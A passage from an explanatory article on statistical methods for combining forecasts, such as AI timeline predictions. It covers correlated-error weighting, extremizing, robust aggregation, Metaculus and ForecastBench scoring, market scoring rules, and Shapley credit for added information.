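where **1** is a column of ones. In other words, invert the matrix, add up each row, and divide each total by the sum of all the totals.

Suppose three sources forecast the date of an AI milestone and each is typically wrong by 12 months. The first two have an error correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent. The row totals are 0.53, 0.53 and 1, which gives these results:

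| Rule | Weights | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 8.8 months |
| Average the correlated pair first | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 8.4 months |
| Error-minimising weights | 0.26, 0.26, 0.49 | 8.4 months |

Averaging the pair first gives almost all of the gain and requires knowing only which sources belong together. As the correlation between the pair approaches 1, their combined weight falls to one half, so error-minimising weights have independence of clones, meaning that adding a copy of a source doesn't change the combined forecast. At a correlation of exactly 1, the matrix has no inverse, so the analyst has to delete the copy before using the formula.

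The formula can also give a source a negative weight. For two sources with typical errors of s₁ and s₂ and an error correlation of r, the weight of the second is

(s₁² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

The second source's weight is negative if the correlation between the two sources' errors, r, is greater than the ratio of their typical errors, s₁/s₂. With typical errors of 10 and 15 months and a correlation of 0.9, the weights are 1.64 and −0.64. If the first source forecasts the milestone in 24 months and the second forecasts it in 30, the combined forecast is about 20 months.

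The combined date is earlier than either source's forecast because the second source tends to make the same mistakes as the first, only larger. When its date is the later of the two, both are probably too late. If the correlation is 0.9, these weights reduce the typical error from the first source's 10 months to 8.8. If it is actually 0.6, they raise the error to 13.1 months, which is worse than the plain average's 11.2. Ruling out negative weights would mean using the first source alone here, with a typical error of 10 months at either correlation.

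### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Because the correlations are never known exactly, weights that are optimal in theory often give less accurate forecasts than a plain average. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name that *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces to a 2004 paper by James Stock and Mark Watson.

A plain average of forecasts can beat a combination that uses weights estimated from data, and the usual explanation is estimation error. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises an analysis by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, who found that this can happen when the best weights are close to equal. Weighting ten sources requires estimating 10 variances and 45 correlations, and a mistake in any of them affects the weights.

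If the errors are normally distributed and average zero, estimating the weights of n sources from T independent past questions multiplies the expected squared error by (T − 1)/(T − n). In the example with three sources, weights estimated from 10 questions have a typical error of 9.5 months, compared with 8.8 for the plain average. The estimated weights start to be more accurate than the plain average at 25 questions. Hardly any AI timeline has been tested on 25 independent questions, and a source's older results become less relevant when it changes its method.

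Optimal weights often improve little on equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, notes that equal weights are optimal when all sources have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. It also cites work by Graham Elliott showing that the gains from optimal weights are often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) argues that equal performance is a plausible default assumption when nobody knows which source is better.

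Small gains are also hard to detect. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), standard tests of accuracy often can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, even when the weights make a large difference to the forecasts. So if estimated weights don't beat the plain average in a test, one method may still be better than the other.

Metaculus, for example, used to publish a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a sophisticated model to adjust and weight each user's forecasts. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, while the much simpler Community Prediction scored 0.108. Metaculus retired the sophisticated version in November 2024.

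None of this justifies counting four users of one model as four sources. The puzzle arises when weights are estimated from too little data, and someone who knows that four people share a model can merge their forecasts into one source without estimating anything.

### Weighting by skill and similarity

Climate scientists also have to ask how independent their models are, because research groups borrow one another's ideas and code. Climate Extremes' *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles* discusses this question. The traditional approach, known as model democracy, weights every model equally.

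Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, replaced this with a formula that rewards skill and penalises duplication:

weight of model i = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Here Dᵢ is the distance between model i and real observations, and Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model j. The sum covers all the other models. The top of the fraction is the model's skill weight, which shrinks as the model gets further from the observations. The bottom is roughly the number of near-copies of the model, plus one for the model itself. It is 1 for a model with no close neighbours and 2 for each of two identical models, so each of the two gets half the weight it would get alone. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine how quickly skill and similarity fall with distance, and a final step rescales the weights to add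 up to 1.

Knutti and colleagues write that adding an identical model doesn't change the result, which is exactly true only if every other model is either a copy or very distant. Suppose A and B are moderately similar, with a term of 0.5 in the sum, and C resembles neither. If all three are equally skilled, the weights are 29%, 29% and 43%. Adding a copy of A raises A's total to 35% and lowers B's to 22%, while C stays at 43%. Berriaud and Wattenhofer's rules permit this kind of local shift.

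Knutti and colleagues applied the formula to Arctic sea ice. Some models were so inaccurate that they had almost no ice in the present day. To choose σ_D, they treated each model in turn as the real climate and used the others to predict it. They wanted the predicted 5–95% ranges to contain that model's result about 90% of the time, which required a σ_D of at least 0.37. Using only one model per institution raised the minimum to 0.57 and made the ranges about 20% wider. Near-copies may have made the method look more reliable than it was, since a model is easy to predict from its own copy.

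The same formula could combine models of AI timelines. In the next example, A is a detailed model that uses METR's time horizons, B extrapolates the same data directly, and C uses trends in computing power. The assumed similarity terms are 0.8 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 0 for B and C.

| Model | Median date | Near-copies, including itself | Weight if equally skilled | Weight if C's skill weight is half the others' |
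|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2.0 | 26% | 34% |
| B | 2030 | 1.8 | 29% | 38% |
| C | 2036 | 1.2 | 44% | 28% |
| Weighted average date | | | 2032.4 | 2031.4 |

A plain average gives 2031.7. Independence moves the answer toward C, but a poor record can more than cancel that.

Measuring the distances would be the hard part. Climate models produce monthly temperatures and ice cover for the whole Arctic, which can be compared with observations since 1980. A timeline model may produce one date that nobody can check for years, so the skill term would have to rely on intermediate forecasts, such as benchmark scores or revenue. Measuring similarity by comparing final dates would be a mistake, because it would penalise two models that reached the right date by different routes. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own method, although it had little effect on their results. For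 AI timelines, it would be better to base similarity on shared data, equations and authors.

These choices are subjective, so readers need to see how much they affect the results. Knutti and colleagues recommend publishing unweighted results alongside weighted ones and testing several ways of measuring distance.

### When the combined forecast should be more extreme

A weighted average with positive weights lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be too cautious when sources have different evidence. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of two doctors who each put the chance that a patient is healthy at 90%. One has looked only at a scan and the other only at a blood test. Any average of their forecasts is 90%, but someone who had seen both results would be more than 90% sure.

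Extremizing corrects for this by moving the combined forecast further from the prior, which is the probability that everyone would give without their particular evidence. The exact correction for separate evidence uses odds, the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

combined odds = prior odds × (odds from source 1 / prior odds) × (odds from source 2 / prior odds)

*Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) gives a formula that, with an even prior, is equivalent to multiplying the forecasts' odds. It requires the pieces of evidence to be independent given the outcome. Two forecasts of 70% have odds of 7/3 each, so the combined odds are 49/9, or a probability of 84%. If both sources used the same evidence, the correct combined forecast is still 70%.

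Kahn's model covers the cases in between. It adds up the sources' log-odds (the logarithms of their odds), measured from the prior, and gives each of N equally good, well-calibrated sources a weight of 1/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). Here ρ is the correlation between their log-odds among questions with the same outcome, so the outcomes themselves don't inflate it. With an even prior, the combined forecast is:

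| Correlation ρ | Two forecasts of 70% | Ten forecasts of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 74% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |

At a correlation of 1, ten sources each get a tenth of the weight, so this rule has independence of clones as long as ρ is right. In Kahn's simulations, the rule that treated every source as independent got rapidly worse as the correlation and the number of sources increased. The plain average did poorly when the correlation was low, but did about as well as the full model at a correlation of 0.5.

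Overconfident sources need the opposite correction. If two sources with separate evidence both forecast 70%, but each one's log-odds should be halved to make it well calibrated, then with an even prior their combined forecast is also 70%.

The prior also determines the direction of the adjustment. Suppose two sources each give a 30% chance of AGI by 2030.

| Prior | Combined forecast, same evidence | Combined forecast, separate evidence |
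|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 62% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 16% |

If the prior is 10%, both sources have found evidence for early AGI, and together they make it more likely than not. If the prior is 50%, both have found evidence against it. People who disagree about the prior will therefore disagree about whether extremizing should raise or lower the same two forecasts. Moving every forecast away from 50% assumes a prior of 50%, which few people would accept for a question like this.

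### Shared and private information

Satopää argues that it isn't quite right to say, as people often do, that an average gives shared information too much weight because every source includes it. A numerical example shows why. Four analysts forecast AI companies' combined revenue next year, starting from a baseline of $100 billion. All four have seen evidence that adds $20 billion. Each also has private evidence, worth +$10, −$4, +$6 and $0 billion, so they forecast $130, $116, $126 and $120 billion. If the effects add up, the best forecast from all the evidence is $132 billion.

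The analysts' average of $123 billion correctly counts the shared $20 billion once but includes only a quarter of each analyst's private evidence. Extremizing brings in more of the private evidence but also exaggerates the shared evidence. If the shared evidence and each analyst's private evidence are equally variable, the best compromise is to multiply the average's distance from the baseline by 1.6. That gives $137 billion, which is closer to $132 billion than the average is but overstates the shared evidence by $12 billion.

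Asking people to predict other people's forecasts as well as make their own can separate shared evidence from private evidence. Asa Palley and Jack Soll have proposed methods that do this. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows how the approach can work perfectly in a simple case like the one above. The first analyst doesn't know the second's private evidence, so the best prediction of the second's forecast is $120 billion, the baseline plus the shared evidence. Subtracting this from each analyst's forecast leaves the effect of that analyst's private evidence, and adding both differences to the $120 billion gives $132 billion.

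The extra question can also distinguish cases in which the forecasts are identical. In an example from Babichenko and Garber, Yes and No start out equally likely, and each of three pieces of evidence points to the right answer 75% of the time. One expert sees the first two pieces and the other sees the last two. If the shared piece points to Yes and both private pieces point to No, each expert says 50%, although the three pieces together imply 25%. If every piece points the other way, both experts still say 50%, but the three pieces together imply 75%. No rule that uses only the two forecasts can tell these cases apart. But each expert will expect the other to say 70% on average if the shared piece points to Yes, and 30% if it points to No.

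For more complicated patterns of overlap, Frongillo and colleagues prove that asking as many well-chosen questions as there are experts is enough to recover all the information. With only half that many questions, even the best method can miss half the information in the worst case. They pay experts to predict each other's answers, and pay more for closer predictions, which makes honesty worthwhile for each expert if the others are honest too.

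The method is demanding because the experts have to know what the others have probably seen. In the revenue example, the combined forecast is the sum of the four forecasts minus three times the predicted answer. If the first analyst predicts $125 billion instead of $120 billion, the result falls by $15 billion, to $117 billion. With 300 panellists, the method would multiply the same mistake by 299. Averaging many people's predictions would help, but not if they all overestimated how much the others knew.

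The formula also lacks independence of clones. If someone copies the first analyst's $130 billion, it counts the analyst's private evidence twice and gives $142 billion, so the organiser still has to identify the copies.

### Rules for unknown overlap

Often nobody knows how much evidence two sources share. One approach is to combine their forecasts with a rule that limits regret in the worst case. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) define regret as the rule's expected squared error minus that of someone who knew all the sources' evidence.

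An aggregator may have forecasts from two experts, one of whom knows everything the other knows and more, without being able to tell which is better informed. Suppose the prior is even, one expert knows nothing and says 50%, and the other knows the answer and says 0% or 100%. A plain average is then 25 percentage points away from the better-informed expert's forecast, which gives a regret of 0.0625. Always following the more extreme forecast has a worst-case regret of at least 0.0714. The best possible rule has a worst-case regret of 0.0225.

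If the two experts have separate evidence but the prior is unknown, Arieli and colleagues suggest using the average of the two forecasts as the prior in the odds formula. Two forecasts of 70% then give 70%, while forecasts of 90% and 50% give 79%. The rule's regret is never more than 0.0260, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. If one source is an exact copy of the other, the rule gives their shared forecast, so it is safe in that case even though it assumes separate evidence.

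With many experts and an unknown prior, no rule does meaningfully better in the worst case than always forecasting 50%. The worst case assumes the most misleading prior and evidence possible, so large groups may still be useful. The result also shows how valuable a reasonable prior is.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) studies forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, when the prior is known. Its method averages the forecasts and multiplies the average's distance from the prior by a fixed number. The next table shows how much of the possible improvement over the prior this achieves with five sources in two cases. In the first, all the sources have the same evidence. In the second, each source has a separate piece of evidence, and the pieces are equally variable and add up to the answer.

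| Multiplier | Same evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 100% | 36% |
| 1.67 | 56% | 56% |
| 5 | −1,500% | 100% |

A multiplier of 5 is perfect for five sources with separate evidence, but if the sources are copies, it makes the forecast far worse than the prior. Extremizing only a little is therefore safer when the overlap is unknown. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, across a much wider range of patterns in which extra evidence has diminishing value, a plain average of five sources guarantees 34% of the possible improvement and a well-chosen multiplier guarantees 41%. Picking one source at random guarantees 20%.

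Other work changes the assumptions about what the aggregator knows. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes a model by Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin in which the aggregator understands each source individually but not the correlation between them. Someone who has read several AI timeline reports closely but can't tell how much their authors influenced one another is in a similar position. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) finds that earlier rules can perform poorly when the aggregator doesn't know what values the outcome might take.

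### Repeated updates in a crowd forecast

A person who updates a forecast ten times should not count ten times in the combined forecast. The simplest solution is to use only each person's latest forecast. Metaculus does this before calculating its Community Prediction, a recency-weighted median.

In an example from Metaculus, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60% on the first day, so the Community Prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, which lowers the Community Prediction to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it falls to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts. By default, Metaculus leaves bots out of its combined forecasts, so nobody can sway the result by running many copies of the same bot.

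Recency weights are useful because an old forecast may predate important news. Suppose a forecast loses half its weight every 30 days. One person said 30% ninety days ago, another said 40% sixty days ago, and a third says 60% today. The weights are 1/8, 1/4 and 1, and the weighted average is 54%, compared with 43% for a plain average.

Restating a forecast can change the combined forecast even though it earns no extra credit in a score. If the first person looks at the latest news and says 30% again, their forecast is now current and deserves full weight, which lowers the average to 44%. Metaculus has a "reaffirming" button for recording an unchanged forecast. Someone could press it every day without thinking, but they would never get more than one person's full weight.

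Recency weights don't correct for shared evidence, and they can make the problem worse. If 50 people update on the same METR estimate this morning, their forecasts are all recent but depend on one number. Someone with different evidence who last updated two months ago would get only a quarter of the weight that each of them gets.

The best evidence for such methods comes from the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project took part in. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes, with polls that asked people for probabilities. The market beat a simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers reduced the weight of old forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the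 start of long questions.

The tournament had many forecasters answering hundreds of questions, so the researchers had far more data for choosing weights than anyone has for AI timelines. This may explain why unequal weights helped, which seems to conflict with the forecast combination puzzle. The comparison also combined three adjustments, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recency weights.

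### Choosing a team of AI forecasters

AI systems make it easy to test many combinations of forecasts on the same questions. Aitchison and colleagues asked which models to use if they could make only five forecasts per question. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on forecasting questions. The 113 yes/no questions came from a Metaculus tournament and resolved between May and July 2025.

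A model can give different answers when asked the same question again, so a team could include up to three forecasts from one model. This allowed 101 different teams. Aitchison and colleagues averaged each team's forecasts, limited the average to between 5% and 95%, and calculated its Metaculus Baseline score.

The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To measure how much each model mattered, the researchers compared this team with the best team that left the model out:

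| Model left out | Loss in average score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 1.7 points |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | About 0.6 points |
| GPT-5 | Less than 0.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Less than 0.1 points |

Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each easy to replace because the other could largely stand in, but the team might still need one of them. This matters when paying sources for what they add.

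Another test varied the weights continuously. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved on the better of the two by at most about 0.6 points, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. In the best mixture of the three, the specially trained model had 56% of the weight, Gemini 26% and GPT-5 18%.

The study has no confidence intervals. Aitchison and colleagues regard the ranking of contributions as robust and the exact sizes as only indicative, but even the ranking could depend on very few questions. A loss of 1.7 points per question is about 190 points over all 113. Suppose four of a team's five forecasts were 5%, Grok 4's was 80%, and the event happened. Grok 4's forecast would have raised the average from 5% to 20%, which is worth 200 points, so one such question could account for the whole difference.

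The researchers used the same questions to choose the best of 101 teams and to measure its score. The winner is likely to be partly lucky, so its score probably overstates how well it would do on new questions. The researchers could check this by choosing a team on half of the questions, scoring it on the other half, and repeating this with many random splits. If the chosen teams kept including Grok 4, and including it improved the score on the other half, the case for including it would be much stronger.

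## Copying, and credit for added information

A score can reward a source for being accurate or for adding information that other sources lack. Readers who want one forecast to rely on only need it to be accurate, so a copy of a good crowd forecast is as useful to them as the original. Anyone who pays forecasters or combines their forecasts also needs to know what information each forecast adds to the others.

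### What copying earns on Metaculus

Metaculus ranks people in its tournaments by their Peer scores. If pᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gave to what happened,

Peer score = 100 × (ln pᵢ − average of ln pⱼ over all the other forecasters)

Each difference between two forecasters counts for one and against the other, so the Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

Suppose three people forecast 20%, 60% and 70%, and a fourth knows nothing about the question and copies them.

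| What the fourth person copies | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No |
|---|---|---|
| The average, 50% | +13 | +9 |
| The median, 60% | +31 | −14 |

Copying the average never scores below zero, whatever the outcome, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved the equivalent result for Brier scores measured relative to other forecasters. Copying a median can lose points on a single question, but Metaculus notes that its Community Prediction, a median, has a positive Peer score on average. The copier's points come from the other participants, since the scores add up to zero. Each copier also earns fewer points as more people copy. If ten people copied the average in this example, each would earn a quarter as much as a lone copier.

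Copiers can also make the crowd's forecast worse. Sempere and Lawsen point out that copiers slow the crowd's response to news because they rarely come back to update their forecasts. If ten people follow a question closely and 30 others copy their forecast of 50%, news that moves the ten to 80% raises the average only to 57.5% and leaves the median at 50%. Giving recent forecasts more weight shortens this delay but doesn't remove it.

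Metaculus's main defence against copying is to hide the Community Prediction when a question opens, by default for two or three days and in some tournaments for weeks. Some questions give this hidden period half or all of the weight in a forecaster's coverage. Three days is less than 1% of the life of a one-year question, so without the extra weight, a copier who waits for the crowd's forecast loses very little. A spot score taken just before Metaculus reveals the crowd's forecast prevents this by counting only the forecasts standing at that moment. Metaculus also considered ranking people at 10% of a question's life, but that would often leave time to copy.

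A forecaster who can't see one crowd's forecast can still look up another, such as the price of a similar question on a prediction market. Bastani and colleagues expect that AI systems may increasingly do so without being asked.

Metaculus's former Relative score compared each forecast with the median of the others, so copying the median earned zero. The median was so hard to beat that most people had negative scores. Many found this demoralising, and Metaculus replaced the Relative score with the Peer score. It thanked Sempere, who had helped prove that forecasters can benefit from copying under relative scores, for first suggesting the idea behind the Peer score.

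### ForecastBench and the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants on its main leaderboard the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any AI model on these questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus compared 527 entrants, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market price. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own models did much better when they were given the price. On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, their typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored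 70.9.

The test was harder than Dominus's summary suggests, because it compared entrants with the market's price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus describes a comparison with the price entrants had seen, which was ten days older. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entrant who copied the older price exactly would therefore trail by 0.0076 and, with enough questions, would count as significantly worse than the market. The choice of price affects the count more than the conclusion, since 239 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than the newer price and 204 did no better than the older one. The 442 failures are also far from independent, because many entries are versions of the same model answering the same questions. Some entries may never have received a price.

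The superforecasters' median and an AI system from the company Cassi came closest to beating the market, with leads of 0.017 and 0.022 over the newer price. Both leads are significant without the correction for multiple tests. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its human benchmark in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it had done well on the same market questions.

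The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, tests whether AI systems are as accurate as superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one between them would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. These results don't conflict with Dominus's, since staying close to the same price can make two forecasters equally accurate. They don't prove parity either. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. The institute planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

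### Measuring what a forecast adds

Subtracting the market's score from everyone's can't show who adds information. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a developer of forecasting systems, points out that if everyone answers the same questions, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The Peer score also leaves the ranking unchanged when everyone forecasts the same questions for the same length of time.

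The preprint instead fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price, then adds a source's forecasts and measures how much the average log score improves. A source that is less accurate than the market can still do well if its departures from the price are informative. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the average improvement was about 0.001 from an AI model and about 0.09 from superforecasters.

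These figures include a correction, because adding even random numbers to a fitted model appears to improve it by about 1/(2N), where N is the number of questions. The correction is 0.018 for a superforecaster who answered 28 questions, so most of the superforecasters' improvement is real. But the improvement comes from a single round, and part of it may reflect known biases in market prices that anyone could correct. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between them ran from 0.004 to 0.177. The measure is also too noisy to rank individual models. In the preprint, ranking the models separately on each half of the questions produced two rankings with a correlation of only 0.09.

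Other tests give mixed results on whether adding AI forecasts to market prices improves accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the prices in heavily traded markets, but the best mixture of the two, which gave the system about a third of the weight, was more accurate than either. In *ForecastGym* (2026), giving the average of four AI models a weight of 20% produced a Brier score of 0.179, worse than the market's 0.176. A smaller weight probably wouldn't have helped, because a mixture's Brier score is a quadratic function of the weight, and the published scores imply that it rises as soon as the AI forecasts get any weight.

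### Paying only for improvements

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a way to reward added information directly. Under a market scoring rule, there is one current forecast, which anyone can change at any time. Whoever changes it receives

payment = score of the new forecast − score of the previous forecast

The score can be any proper scoring rule. A forecaster can't affect the previous forecast's score, so someone who forecasts only once does best by being honest. Copying or restating the current forecast earns zero.

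The next table uses the log score multiplied by 100, with a starting forecast of 30% set by the organiser.

| Forecaster | New forecast | Payment if Yes | Payment if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +51 | −34 |
| B, copying A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 80% | +47 | −92 |
| D | 70% | −13 | +41 |
| Total | | +85 | −85 |

The intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the starting forecast and the last one. The organiser therefore avoids paying for the same information twice, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) puts it. With a starting forecast of 50%, the organiser would pay at most 69 points in total, however many people took part. Forecasters have to put down a deposit because their payments can be negative.

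Repeating a forecast earns zero only while the current forecast still matches it. If A repeated its 50% forecast after D, it would be lowering the current forecast from 70%, which is a new bet. A's two payments would then add up to 17 points whatever the outcome, because A had raised the forecast when it was low and lowered it when it was high.

Someone who reaches the same view independently also earns nothing for repeating it. This may seem unfair, but someone with separate evidence should add it to the current forecast. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) explains that a rational participant treats the current forecast as a prior and updates it with their own evidence. If the forecast starts at 50% and A's evidence raises it to 70%, B's equally strong separate evidence should raise it to 84%.

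Even then, the rule favours whoever forecasts first. If 84% is the right probability, A can expect about 20 points and B about 6, although their evidence was equally good. This is reasonable if the organiser wants information early, but it makes the points a poor measure of skill.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley credit

Leave-one-out credit is the score of a forecast that combines every source minus the score of the same combination without the source being credited. It doesn't depend on which source forecast first. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) uses it to study forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. For one week in Massachusetts in December 2021, the least accurate of nine models contributed the most, because it was the only one whose forecast was too high and it offset the errors of the rest.

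One such week may be luck, since a model that is always too high will look valuable whenever the others are too low. In a larger comparison of ten models over 109 weeks, more accurate models generally contributed more, though the second most accurate model contributed the most. Five of the ten made the combined forecast worse.

Leave-one-out credit fails when sources duplicate each other. Suppose A and B always make identical forecasts, and adding either one improves the combined Brier score by 0.06. C has separate information that improves it by another 0.02. Removing either A or B changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get zero credit, while C gets 0.02. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly in the position of A and B when Aitchison and colleagues tested teams of AI models.

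Shapley credit, which comes from game theory, avoids this by imagining that the sources join one at a time. It averages a source's contribution over every possible order of joining. For n sources,

credit of source i = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [value with i − value without i]

where the sum covers every group of other sources that could have joined before i, and s is the size of the group. A joins before B in half of the orders and contributes 0.06 in those, so its average is 0.03.

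| Source | Improvement if used alone | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
| B, identical to A | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Shapley credits add up to the total improvement over the starting forecast. Kim and colleagues' credits don't, because they had no starting forecast and so left out the case where a source joins first. Only two of their ten models had negative Shapley credit, because it is easier to improve a small group of models than one that already includes all the others. Free software such as *modelimportance* (2026) calculates both measures.

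Equal shares are fair if A and B worked independently, but not if B copied A. If nine people copied A, A's credit would fall to 0.006. Shapley credit also rewards fake accounts. A forecaster who has the same information as one independent rival gets half the credit for it, but can get two-thirds by opening a second account.

Both measures depend on how the organiser combines forecasts. If two sources with separate evidence both say 70%, a plain average stays at 70% when either is removed, so neither gets leave-one-out credit. A rule that treats their evidence as separate gives 84% with both and 70% with one, so each gets credit if the event happens.

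### Incentives to exaggerate and withhold

Leave-one-out credit from a plain average rewards exaggeration. Suppose four sources say 50% and a fifth believes 60%. The fifth maximises its expected credit by bringing the average of all five to 60%, which requires a forecast of 100%. A market scoring rule avoids this problem because each new forecast replaces the last one.

Market scoring rules have a different weakness. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) notes that they guarantee honesty only from forecasters who don't plan ahead. Suppose the current forecast is 50% and A believes 80%. A would expect to earn 19 points by moving the forecast straight to 80%. But if A first said 20%, and a trusting, uninformed B then lowered the forecast to 10%, A could raise it to 80% and expect to earn 72 points in total, mostly at B's expense.

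Scores relative to other forecasters discourage people from sharing what they know, because rivals can use it. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of Metaculus's ten top-ranked forecasters had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster said they had written fewer comments after realising that "it's better for me not to share". Under a market scoring rule, people have the same reason to keep quiet until they have made their last forecast. After that, they can explain their reasoning without reducing their payments, because later changes to the market's forecast don't affect them.

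Organisers may also want properties that marginal credit can't provide. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) found that such credit conflicted with other desired conditions for a fixed pool of payments, so its payment rule rewarded accuracy instead. One source that received large weights in the combined forecast ranked only eighth in total payments.

### Credit for public AI forecasters

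Executives, researchers and scenario authors don't all forecast in the same market, but a scorer can imitate a shared market by comparing each statement with the public forecast from the day before. Suppose the public forecast for an AI milestone is 20% in March, when forecaster A publishes an analysis that gives 60%. Others adopt A's view, and by July the public forecast is 50%. Forecaster B then says 60%. If the milestone happens, A earns 110 points and B earns 18.

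The July forecasts alone would make A and B look equally valuable. Leave-one-out credit calculated in July could make A look worthless, because removing A's forecast would leave all the copies of it in place. A widely copied source can therefore get proper credit only if the scorer knows what people believed before the source published its forecast.

This imitation can still pay for the same information twice. If C copies A the next day, before the public forecast has moved, C also earns 110 points. To prevent this, the scorer would have to update the reference forecast after every public statement, which requires a judgement about how far each statement should have moved it. For each statement, the scorer would need to know:

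- the event, the deadline and the probability
- the date of first publication and of any later change
- the public forecast immediately beforehand
- the people, data and models that the forecaster relied on

Most public statements about AI lack at least one of these. Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problems included no probability, so nobody can say exactly how far it departed from earlier forecasts. Mayland's explanation that a forecast of 40% rested mainly on that remark is unusually helpful, because it shows that Hassabis deserves some of the credit if the forecast does well. Dates alone wouldn't show this, because a later forecaster may have reached the same view independently, and the first to publish may have heard it privately from someone else.

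Public forecasters can choose to speak only when they think the consensus is wrong, so a scorer should fix the list of questions beforehand. Most forecasters will then have no forecast on many of the questions, and Kim and colleagues warn that Shapley credit is highly sensitive to such gaps. The number of groups of sources to evaluate also doubles with each added source, passing a billion at 30.

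The biggest obstacle is that few questions have resolved. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' lead over the market was only about twice its standard error after 57 questions. A source with half that lead and equally variable results would need about 230 independent questions for the same confidence. AI Forecast Ledger had only five settled forecasts in August 2026, spread over several people. Estimating added information is more realistic for groups, such as company leaders or superforecasters, whose members have answered many of the same questions.
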